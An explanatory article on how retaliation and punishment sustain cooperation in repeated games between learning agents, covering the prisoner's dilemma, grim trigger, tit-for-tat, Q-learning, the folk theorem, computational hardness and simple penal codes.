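# Retaliation and punishment as enforcement of cooperation in repeated games between learning agents

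## What are repeated games, learning agents and punishment?

A repeated game is a mathematical model of agents that interact repeatedly and can base each move on what happened before. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use these models to study how cooperation can last among agents that pursue their own payoffs and have no court or contract to bind them. The usual explanation is that an agent that stops cooperating will suffer a loss later. But another agent has to impose that loss, and an observer who sees only the harmful act may mistake it for unprovoked aggression.

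Suppose an observer has a record of three rounds from the middle of a long game between two agents, A and B. In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting means taking more for oneself at the other's expense.

| Round | A | B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 42 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 43 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |

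In rounds 41 to 43 of the log, A defects every time, while B defects twice and then cooperates. At least three strategies could explain A's play. A might defect in every round whatever B does. A might be playing grim trigger, which cooperates until it observes a defection and then defects forever. If B first defected in round 12, for example, A would have defected in every round from 13 onward in response. Or A might be playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action. In that case, A's defections in rounds 42 and 43 copy B's in rounds 41 and 42, and A's defection in round 41 copies one that B made in round 40, just before the log begins.

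### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The payoffs in the log come from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between what is good for each agent and what is good for both. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. If both choose the action that gets them more, they end up with 1 each, but they would have had 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its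 own.

Any four payoffs in the same order make a prisoner's dilemma. The literature calls them temptation (here 5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0). The label "punishment" is misleading here, because two agents can receive that payoff forever without either punishing the other. Most work on the repeated game also requires that two rewards exceed one temptation plus one sucker payoff. Here 6 exceeds 5, so agents who take turns exploiting each other cannot earn more than they would by always cooperating.

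The prisoner's dilemma was studied as a repeated game from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it one hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games of indefinite length. He also described the strategy now called grim trigger and noted that it is an equilibrium strategy in the indefinite version.

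The stage game is the single interaction that the agents repeat. A history is the list of everything both agents have done so far, and a strategy, as Slantchev (2004) defines it in *Game Theory*, is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, two rounds have sixteen possible histories, and ten rounds have more than a million, all of which a strategy has to cover, including those that will never occur. In practice, people write strategies as short rules, and small differences in wording matter. Slantchev gives two versions of grim trigger. In one, only the partner's defection triggers permanent defection. In the other, the player's own defection triggers it too, so a player who defects first keeps defecting while the partner retaliates.

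To compare strategies, one needs a way to add up payoffs over time. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round counts against the same payoff now. An agent that receives payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on values the whole stream at

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …

A constant payoff c in every round has a discounted total of c/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, mutual cooperation forever is worth 3/0.1 = 30, and mutual defection forever is worth 10. The discount factor can represent either impatience or the probability that there will be another round, in which case δ = 0.9 describes a game that lasts ten rounds on average. It matters that the agents know of no last round, because in a known last round neither has any future payoff to lose.

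Repetition adds new equilibria. If two players both follow grim trigger with δ = 0.9, each expects a total of 30. A player that defects gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Defecting later does not help, because the comparison is the same in every round. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, with 10 each. Showing that two agents have reached an equilibrium therefore does not show whether they cooperate.

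The log of the two grim trigger players contains only rounds of mutual cooperation. Those rounds are on path, meaning they arise when everyone follows the equilibrium. The instruction to defect forever after a breach applies only off path, in situations that can arise only through a deviation, which is an action that departs from what the current pattern of play prescribes. The threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation, and if it succeeds, neither player ever carries it out.

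An agent's behavior in the situations that arise during play reveals very little about what its strategy prescribes for situations that don't arise. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives an example. Against a player who always defects, one best response is to defect until the other player has cooperated ten times, and then cooperate forever. The clause about cooperating doesn't lower the agent's payoff, because its condition is never met. An agent with that clause and an agent without it would leave identical records against this opponent, and only an opponent who acted differently could reveal the difference.

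### Learning agents

A learning agent develops its strategy from experience, whereas game theory usually takes strategies as given. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward actions that have led to higher total rewards. The program is not given a definition of cooperation or told that it has a partner.

Q-learning is the simplest widely studied method of this kind. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a situation and an action. The entry, written Q(s, a), estimates the discounted total the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then always takes the action with the highest entry. After every round the agent corrects one entry. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write out the correction for the repeated prisoner's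 dilemma. With δ for the discount factor, where computer scientists usually write γ, it reads

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation before the round, a is the action the agent took, r is the payoff it received, and s′ is the situation afterward. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for s′ across the available actions a′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves the old entry toward the new evidence.

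Suppose δ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and the agent's entry for defecting after a round of mutual cooperation is 20. The agent defects and gets 5, and its best entry in the situation that follows is 10. This gives a new estimate of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is 6 below the old entry, so the agent lowers the entry by a tenth of 6, to 19.4. If the partner plays grim trigger, then over many new games this entry will fall toward 14, while the entry for cooperating in the same situation will approach 30. The agent thus learns the totals from the equilibrium calculation above by trial and error, without representing a threat.

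Most of the time, a Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest entry. With a small probability ε, it picks the other one, so it keeps testing actions it currently rates as worse. Some of its defections are therefore experiments rather than responses to what the partner did. When both agents learn at once, each estimates the value of its actions against a partner whose behavior is changing, so an entry that was accurate a thousand rounds ago may now be wrong.

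What the agent can learn depends on how its situation, s, is defined. If the agent remembers only the last round, s consists of the two actions played in that round. This gives four possible situations. A strategy without randomness picks one of two actions in each, so there are sixteen such strategies, which Usui and Ueda (2021) examine one by one in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Four of them matter most here. The last one in the table, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last action after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

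| Strategy | After both cooperated | After it cooperated and the partner defected | After it defected and the partner cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |

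An agent that remembers only one round can play a simplified version of grim trigger, in which it cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the previous round. As long as neither agent errs or experiments, this is equivalent to punishing a breach forever. But if both happen to cooperate in the same round by chance, the one-round version resumes cooperation, which full grim trigger would never do. An agent with no memory cannot base its response on past play and so, as Bertrand and colleagues point out, cannot learn to retaliate.

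The table also shows why the log at the beginning is so uninformative. A's moves in rounds 42 and 43 both followed mutual defection, so only the last column applies, and three of the four strategies agree there. The log is evidence against win-stay, lose-shift, which would have returned to cooperation in round 42. The other three differ in what they do after mutual cooperation or after exploiting a cooperator, so a test has to put A in one of those situations to tell them apart.

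### Retaliation, punishment, enforcement and hostility

Everyday language runs these four together. Retaliation is the broadest of the three that involve a response: a harmful action taken because of what the other agent did earlier. "Because" here means that the harm would not have followed if the other agent had acted differently. The earlier act need not have been a breach of anything. In the group experiments of *I Dare You to Punish Me*, people punished free riders, and such acts could escalate into vendettas, with punishment answering punishment. A free rider who strikes back at a punisher is retaliating, and if the blow deters anything, it deters the policing of free riders. (Vendettas were rare when the participants played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs; three of seven sessions had none.)

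Punishment is retaliation that follows a deviation and lowers the deviator's payoff. If a tit-for-tat player's partner defects once and then returns to cooperating, the tit-for-tat player defects once in reply, and the partner gets 0 in that round instead of 3. Biologists often use a narrower definition. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, start from Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker's classic definition, in which one individual cheats, the victim accepts a temporary loss in order to harm the cheat, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively toward the punisher. Male cleaner fish, which feed on the parasites of larger "client" fish, punish a female partner that cheats a client the two are serving together. Raihani and Bshary would not count exploiting a cheat in return as punishment, because the punisher may lose nothing by it. Game theorists do count it, and in the prisoner's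 dilemma defection is the only punishment available.

The third part of the biologists' definition, the change in the cheat's behavior, is better kept separate because punishment often fails to cause it. Raihani and Bshary review two-player experiments with people in which a defector's next move depended heavily on whether the partner had cooperated. Once the researchers accounted for that, punishing the defector did not make cooperation more likely, and in some studies made it less likely.

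Enforcement is punishment that keeps a pattern of play in place because expecting it makes deviation unprofitable. The same punishing strategy can enforce cooperation in one game and fail to in another. For two grim trigger players with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, cooperating has a total discounted payoff of 30 and defecting has 14, so the expected punishment keeps them cooperating. With δ = 0.2, cooperating yields 3.75 and defecting yields 5 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 5.25. Punishment still follows the defection and lowers the deviator's payoff in every later round, but it no longer enforces cooperation because defecting yields more overall.

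Whether an agent enforces cooperation thus depends on the incentives it creates. These depend on how the agent responds to a deviation, how much that response lowers the deviator's payoffs, and how much weight the deviator gives to future payoffs. It doesn't matter whether the agent is angry or intends to punish. Nor does the deviator need a sophisticated expectation of punishment. A Q-learning agent "expects" to lose by defecting if its table holds a lower value for defecting than for cooperating.

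Hostility is a disposition to lower another agent's payoff regardless of what that agent has done. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, came close to isolating it. They gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no cost to themselves. The victims had committed no breach, and the harm could not teach them anything because they could not tell it was deliberate. Most participants behaved consistently over time, and most either did no harm or did as much as the rules allowed.

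Real cases can mix the categories. In many laboratory games the punisher gives up less than the target loses, so a participant who cares about being ahead gains from punishing even if the target never changes its behavior. Raihani and Bshary argue that much human punishment has this competitive function. The unconditional defector in the log is also hard to classify. It lowers B's payoff whatever B does, as a hostile agent would, but in the prisoner's dilemma each defection also earns A one or two points more than cooperating would have in that round. An agent that sought only those points and was indifferent to B's losses could leave the same record.

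## How can the threat of retaliation keep agents cooperating?

The threat of retaliation keeps an agent cooperating if the agent expects to lose more from the retaliation than it gains by defecting. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects on a cooperating partner gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. It then loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection that follows, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Whether the threat works depends on how many such rounds follow and how heavily the agent discounts them.

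### How patient do the agents have to be?

Under grim trigger, the mutual defection never ends. An agent that keeps cooperating has a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, and those later rounds are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

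δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

The numerator is what the agent gains by defecting once, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls from that round to each later round. A milder punishment makes this drop smaller, so the agents have to be more patient for the threat to deter them. If mutual defection paid 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 2/3. If δ is the probability of another round, a δ of 1/2 means the game lasts two rounds on average, so permanent punishment can deter agents even when they expect a fairly short game.

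Punishment doesn't have to last forever. Suppose that after a breach both agents defect for k rounds and then go back to cooperating. The deviator gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next k rounds, so the threat works if

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1

One round of punishment is never enough, because δ is always below 1. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.62. With three rounds the threshold falls to 0.54, and with ten it is within a thousandth of the grim trigger threshold. So most of the deterrent effect of permanent punishment comes from its first few rounds.

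Tit-for-tat works differently, because the deviator decides when the punishment ends. A tit-for-tat player copies its partner's last action, so the partner is always in one of two situations: the tit-for-tat player is about to cooperate or about to defect. That leaves the partner three courses worth comparing. It can always cooperate, for a total of 3/(1 − δ). It can always defect, for 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which is the same as against grim trigger and is unprofitable from δ = 1/2 upward. Or it can alternate, defecting while the tit-for-tat player cooperates and then cooperating while the tit-for-tat player retaliates. Its payoffs are then 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, with a total of 5/(1 − δ²). Always cooperating is at least as good as alternating if

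3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²)

Because 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this reduces to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in Nash equilibrium only if δ is at least 2/3.

| Response to a breach | What the deviator loses afterward | Lowest δ that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection forever (grim trigger) | 2 in every later round | 0.50 |
| Mutual defection for three rounds | 2 in each of three rounds | 0.54 |
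| Mutual defection for two rounds | 2 in each of two rounds | 0.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 in the next round, if it then cooperates | 0.67 |
| Mutual defection for one round | 2 in the next round | none |

Tit-for-tat can deter defection with a single round of retaliation because the deviator has to cooperate during that round to end the punishment. The deviator loses 3 points by getting 0 instead of 3, whereas it would lose only 2 in a round of mutual defection.

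An agent with δ = 0.6 falls between these thresholds. Cooperating forever is worth 7.5 to it. Defecting against a grim trigger player is worth only 6.5, so the agent cooperates. Alternating between defection and cooperation against a tit-for-tat player is worth about 7.8, so the agent keeps exploiting its partner and accepting the retaliation.

### The folk theorem

Threats can sustain many patterns of play besides constant cooperation. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was common knowledge among them before anyone published it. Rasmusen (1992) traces the differences between its several versions to how each one defines "many," "outcome" and "equilibrium." The version for discounted games uses the average payoff, which is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ. At δ = 0.9, a discounted total of 30 is an average of 3 per round.

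A combination of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, those pairs are (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). Very patient agents that alternate between (3, 3) and (5, 0) get average payoffs close to 4 and 1.5.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can:

minmax for player i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own actions of i's payoff)

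In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst B can do to A is defect. A's best reply is to defect too, so A's minmax payoff is 1. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give A a lower average, because A could get at least 1 by defecting in every round. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets more than its minmax payoff.

By the theorem, for any feasible and individually rational payoffs, there is a level of patience below 1 such that the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs whenever δ exceeds that level. The proof generalizes grim trigger. The agents follow a sequence of actions that produces the desired averages, and if one of them deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff forever. The gain from one deviation is limited, while the loss recurs in every later round and outweighs the gain once δ is close enough to 1.

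Agents can do this with limited memory. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) includes a version in which sufficiently patient agents that remember only a fixed number of past rounds can come as close as they like to any such payoffs.

The proof has a weakness: holding a deviator to its minmax payoff may also hurt the punishers, who might then prefer not to carry out the punishment. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) avoids this problem by having all agents play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game forever after a deviation. No agent can gain by departing from that equilibrium in any round, so the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing from its strategy after any history, even one that should never occur. However, this threat supports only outcomes that every agent prefers to the stage-game equilibrium. This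 restriction excludes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the stage-game equilibrium and also gives each agent its minmax payoff.

In other games, Friedman's result leaves out many outcomes that threats can sustain. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, use an example in which two agents get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets −2 and its target gets 0. Cooperating is better for each agent whatever the other does, so the only stage-game equilibrium is mutual cooperation, which is also the best outcome for both. Friedman's result adds nothing here because returning to that equilibrium punishes neither agent. But each agent can hold the other to 0 by attacking, so the folk theorem covers every feasible outcome in which both average more than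 0. For example, threats can hold patient agents to a pattern in which both attack in a quarter of the rounds and average about 0.5 each, even though neither would attack in a single game.

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in any two-player game, subgame-perfect equilibria can support all feasible and individually rational payoffs if the agents are patient enough. In their construction, a deviation by either agent starts a punishment of fixed length, after which both return to the original pattern. During the punishment, each agent minimizes the best payoff available to the other, which is called the other's minmax payoff. If either agent departs from the punishment, it starts again. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the largest possible gain from a deviation, but short enough that completing it and returning to the original pattern is still better for each agent than receiving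 its minmax payoff. Such a length always exists if the agents are patient enough.

With three or more players, the result can fail. In another of their examples, three agents each choose one of two options, and all three get 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. Any two agents can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so each agent's minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents an average below 1/4, however patient they are. Whatever probabilities the agents use, there is always an option that two of them each choose with probability at least 1/2, so the third can match them at least a quarter of the time by choosing it too. Because all three always get the same payoff, the agents cannot punish one agent without punishing themselves equally, and they cannot reward anyone for having punished.

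Fudenberg and Maskin therefore required, for games with three or more players, that the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs have as many dimensions as there are players. In the matching game, the set is a line because the three payoffs always move together. If the set has full dimension, the agents can raise one player's average payoff without raising another's. The equilibrium strategies use this to give the punishers a small permanent bonus after they carry out the punishment.

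### Fair and unfair outcomes

The folk theorem identifies a large set of possible outcomes but doesn't predict which will arise. The set includes constant cooperation, constant defection, and much more lopsided arrangements.

Suppose that δ = 0.9, that A defects in every second round while B always cooperates, and that any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. B gets 0 and 3 in alternate rounds. Before a round in which A exploits B, B's expected total is about 14.2 if it complies. If B defects instead, it gets 1 in every round from then on, for a total of 10. Before a round in which both are to cooperate, complying is worth about 15.8 to B and defecting 14. B therefore does better by complying in both situations. A has no reason to deviate either, since it averages about 4 per round under this pattern.

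The same threat of permanent defection that supports fair cooperation also holds this arrangement together. If B refused to be exploited, its refusal would be a deviation and A's response would be punishment, because both terms are defined relative to the pattern in force, fair or not. An observer who establishes that A enforces something still has to find out what A enforces and which agent it disadvantages.

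### What an observer sees when a threat works

If a threat deters every breach, agents never carry it out. Two grim trigger players that make no mistakes therefore leave the same record as two agents that would cooperate no matter what. An observer sees the punishment only if an agent makes an error, tries another action, or breaks the agreement because the threat is too weak.

The amount of retaliation in a record is therefore a poor measure of how well the agents enforce cooperation. The agent with δ = 0.6 that exploits a tit-for-tat player suffers retaliation every second round without changing its behavior. A pair of patient tit-for-tat players may show no retaliation because the threat of it keeps them both cooperating.

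Learning agents are likely to reveal their punishments at some point because they experiment. If two agents sometimes choose actions at random, and each defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds as a result, the first accidental defection comes after about 50 rounds on average. An observer then sees how the other agent responds to an unintended defection.

Agents can also punish by mistake when nobody has deviated. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that agree to choose their actions with certain probabilities but see only the resulting actions, so an unlucky run can look like a breach. In the proposed strategy, agents keep testing whether their partners' actions fit the agreed probabilities and punish permanently once the evidence against a partner is strong enough. Anti-doping authorities similarly monitor an athlete's blood values over several years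 and sanction results that natural variation is very unlikely to produce. One version of the strategy keeps the chance of ever punishing a compliant agent below a level set in advance, but it deters only agents that deviate in the same way in every round. The other version deters all kinds of deviation but has no such limit on false punishment over the whole game.

### A known last round

All these results require that the agents never know they are in the last round. Suppose two agents know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round 10 there is no future payoff to lose, so both defect. In round 9 both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens, so the threat of retaliation deters neither of them, and they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so both agents defect from the start, however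 patient they are.

The argument depends on the stage game having a single equilibrium. If it has several, the agents can agree to play a good one at the end and threaten to switch to a worse one. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work showing that results like the folk theorem can then hold for finite games.

The argument also depends on each agent being certain of how the other makes its decisions. Fudenberg and Maskin analyze finite games in which each agent has a small probability p of being a committed type that plays grim trigger even when doing so is against its interest. With the payoffs used here and no discounting, their reasoning is as follows. Suppose n rounds remain and nobody has defected yet. An ordinary agent that defects now gets at most 5 in this round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of n + 4. If it instead cooperates until its partner defects, it gets 3n from a committed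 partner. From an ordinary partner it gets, in the worst case, 0 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of n − 1. Cooperating is better if

3pn + (1 − p)(n − 1) > n + 4

which simplifies to n > (5 − p)/(2p). If p is 1 percent, both ordinary agents cooperate as long as at least 250 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, this means they cooperate for at least the first 750, even though both are almost certain that the other is an ordinary agent who will defect near the end.

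This explanation brings back the problem of multiple outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in two-player games, changing what the unlikely committed type does can support any outcome that the folk theorem allows in the infinite game. Predicting what the agents will do would therefore require knowing what kinds of irrational behavior they suspect in each other.

### Impatient agents and agents that can leave

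Agents whose discount factor δ is below the grim trigger threshold cannot sustain mutual cooperation in every round. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. With the payoffs used here, such agents can instead take turns exploiting each other.

Suppose A defects in odd rounds and B in even rounds, and both punish any departure from this pattern by defecting forever. An agent whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, and so on, for a total of 5δ/(1 − δ²). If it defects instead, it gets 1 in every round, for a total of 1/(1 − δ). It therefore complies if 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/4. Turn-taking is worse for both agents in the long run than constant cooperation, but it requires less patience because an agent gives up only 1 point when it cooperates.

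These two agents would leave the same record as the tit-for-tat player and the impatient partner that exploits it, because in both pairs the agents take turns defecting while the other cooperates. In the first pair, the threat of permanent defection enforces an agreement, while in the second, retaliation follows every breach without preventing the next one. To tell the pairs apart, the observer would need to know what either agent would do if the other broke the pattern.

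Even patient agents may defect if they can escape punishment. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, consider large populations in which agents can leave their partners at any time and new partners cannot check their history. An agent can then defect on one partner after another, even if all of them play grim trigger. Berker and Conitzer think this is especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to conceal their identity more easily than people can.

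Their solution is to make every new relationship start with low payoffs. In their example, partners get 4 each in the first round, when both defect, and 5 each in the second, when they cooperate partially. They get 8 each in every later round, when they cooperate fully. An agent that defects on a fully cooperating partner gets 14, which is 6 more than it would have got by cooperating. It then has to start again with a new partner, and its payoffs in the first two rounds are 4 and 3 points lower than if it had kept cooperating with the old one. For sufficiently patient agents, the loss of 7 outweighs the gain of 6. Defecting in the second round is no better, because an agent that kept doing so would average 7.5 per round, less than the 8 from full cooperation.

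Berker and Conitzer call the opening rounds, when agents defect on every new partner, a hazing period. This defection looks hostile, and it isn't retaliation, since the newcomer has done nothing to provoke it. But it deters agents from abandoning a partner, because they would face it again with the next one. Successful enforcement otherwise leaves no harm for an observer to see, but every new pair goes through hazing even if nobody ever deviates.

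### Computing the punishments

The folk theorem guarantees that suitable strategies exist, but agents still have to find them. For two players, Michael Littman and Peter Stone used the theorem to design an algorithm that finds an equilibrium of any repeated game in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that even working out the harshest punishment can be intractable with as few as three players. In the game they use to prove this, two punishers each name a node in a network and a color for it. The third agent wins if it guesses a node that either of them named, or if their answers are inconsistent with a valid coloring, in which linked nodes always have different colors. If three colors are enough for a valid coloring of the network's n nodes, the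 punishers can hold the third agent to a payoff of exactly 1/n. Otherwise, it can always get slightly more. An algorithm that computed minmax payoffs precisely would therefore also decide whether a network can be colored with three colors, which is an NP-hard problem.

Borgs and colleagues also ruled out a general shortcut for finding an equilibrium that doesn't require the harshest punishment. They take any game and add a player, the "kibitzer," who picks one of the others, suggests a different action, and collects whatever that player would have gained by switching. If the original players are not in a Nash equilibrium of their own game, the kibitzer can profit from one of them. But every player can guarantee itself at least 0, and the payoffs always add up to 0, so nobody profits in equilibrium. The original players must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of their own game in every round.

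Finding an equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is thus at least as hard as finding one of a two-player game played once. The two-player problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient method for finding it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, show that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can find even a very rough approximation of an equilibrium in one-shot games with enough players, assuming that certain PPAD problems take nearly exponential time. They note that two 2026 preprints from OpenAI and Anthropic, which report refuting a similar assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, do not directly contradict the assumption about PPAD.

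Borgs and colleagues conclude that no efficient, general-purpose learning method can be a best reply to itself in all games with three or more players. If all the others use such a method, an agent may do better with something else. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) report a related limit in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*. They consider several independent learners, such as sellers on an online marketplace, facing a strategic opponent, such as the marketplace's owner. The learners want to do at least as well as any single fixed action would have done, and to leave the owner nothing to gain by varying its strategy to exploit how they learn. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that achieve both goals but have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithms can achieve both in all games unless PPAD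 problems are much easier than researchers believe.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute its practical meaning. They argue that if limited computing power constrains the search for an equilibrium, it should also constrain the search for profitable deviations. They also let agents remember their earlier computations. With these assumptions, an approximate equilibrium can be found in polynomial time if secure public-key encryption exists. The agents follow a fixed sequence of actions until one deviates. The others then use their moves in the game to exchange an encrypted random number, which lets them coordinate a punishment that the deviator cannot predict. Coordinated punishments are easy to compute, while punishments that require the punishers to randomize independently are hard. This is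 a strong reply to the claim that equilibria are intractable, but it assumes that all the agents already know an elaborate protocol, which agents that learn by trial and error would have to discover.

The problem is often easier than the worst case suggests. Berker and Conitzer cite an algorithm that usually solves games with three or more players quickly in practice. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) avoids the difficulty by computing a coarse correlated equilibrium, a less demanding solution in which agents may coordinate through a shared signal. Borgs and colleagues themselves identify an easier class of games, those with few actions in which an agent's payoff depends only on how many of the others choose each action. In one such game, the standard many-player prisoner's dilemma, the agents can punish a deviator by all defecting.

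## Why would an enforcing agent hurt itself or an innocent partner?

A threat is credible only if the agent would carry it out, and punishing a breach can leave the agent worse off than ignoring it. When agents cannot observe each other perfectly, they may also punish innocent partners, sometimes knowing that those partners are innocent. Both kinds of punishment can be necessary to enforce cooperation, though an observer could easily mistake either for spite.

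### When retaliating costs more than forgiving

Subgame perfection rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out. When payoffs are discounted, it is enough to check one-shot deviations, in which an agent departs from its strategy in a single round and follows it again afterward. If an agent cannot gain from a one-shot deviation after any history, it cannot gain from a longer deviation either.

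Two tit-for-tat players can be in four situations, depending on what happened in the last round. The table shows A's payoff from following tit-for-tat and from a one-shot deviation, with B following tit-for-tat throughout.

| Last round | Tit-for-tat prescribes | A's payoffs if it complies | A's payoffs if it deviates once | Complying is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | δ ≥ 2/3 |
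| Only B defected | defect | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| Only A defected | cooperate | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Both defected | defect | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | δ ≤ 1/4 |

Suppose only B defected. If A retaliates, it gets 5, because B copies A's last action and cooperates. B then retaliates in turn, and the two alternate defecting forever. If A cooperates instead, both cooperate from then on. Retaliating is worthwhile for A only if δ is at most 2/3, but the threat of retaliation deters the initial defection only if δ is at least 2/3. After mutual defection, A could give up 1 point by cooperating, which would start the same alternation. This is better for A than continuing to defect if δ is above 1/4.

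No discount factor meets all four conditions. Even at exactly 2/3, the last one fails. Two patient tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium but never a subgame-perfect one.

At δ = 0.9, retaliating after B defects is worth about 26.3 points to A and forgiving is worth 30, so A loses about 3.7 points by retaliating. A program that simply executes tit-for-tat retaliates anyway, and expecting this deters B from defecting. An agent that recalculated its best move after the defection would forgive, and B could exploit that.

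*Reputation and Repeated Games* presents a version of grim trigger in which either agent's defection triggers the punishment. This version passes the check if δ is at least 1/2, because the punishment is mutual defection and neither agent can gain by cooperating alone. A version triggered only by the partner's defection fails, because an agent that has just defected would have to cooperate in the next round even though it knows that its partner will defect.

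### The same punishment for every breach

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that agents using strategies without randomness never need a different response for every possible offense. They need only one initial path, such as constant cooperation, and one punishment path for each player, which makes n + 1 paths in a game with n players. If player j deviates from any of these paths, including its own punishment, the agents switch to the beginning of j's punishment path.

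Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, call such a set of strategies a simple penal code if it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The test is again the one-shot deviation. For every player, on every path and in every round, it must be true that

gain from deviating now ≤ δ × (value of continuing the current path − value of the player's own punishment path)

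with both values counted from the next round. Abreu proved that if any subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomness can produce a given path of play, a simple penal code can produce it too. With discounting, each player has a worst possible equilibrium. If the threat of that equilibrium does not deter a deviation, no credible threat will, and an unused threat costs nothing however harsh it is.

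Agents therefore do not need to "make the punishment fit the crime," as Abreu puts it. They can answer a trivial breach exactly as they would a serious one. A disproportionate response is weak evidence of hostility, because it may be the only response the agents have.

A simple penal code can repair tit-for-tat. Both agents cooperate on the initial path. If A deviates, its punishment path is one round in which A cooperates while B defects, followed by mutual cooperation. B's punishment path is the same with the roles swapped. The only change from tit-for-tat is that an agent does not retaliate when it is being punished for its own deviation.

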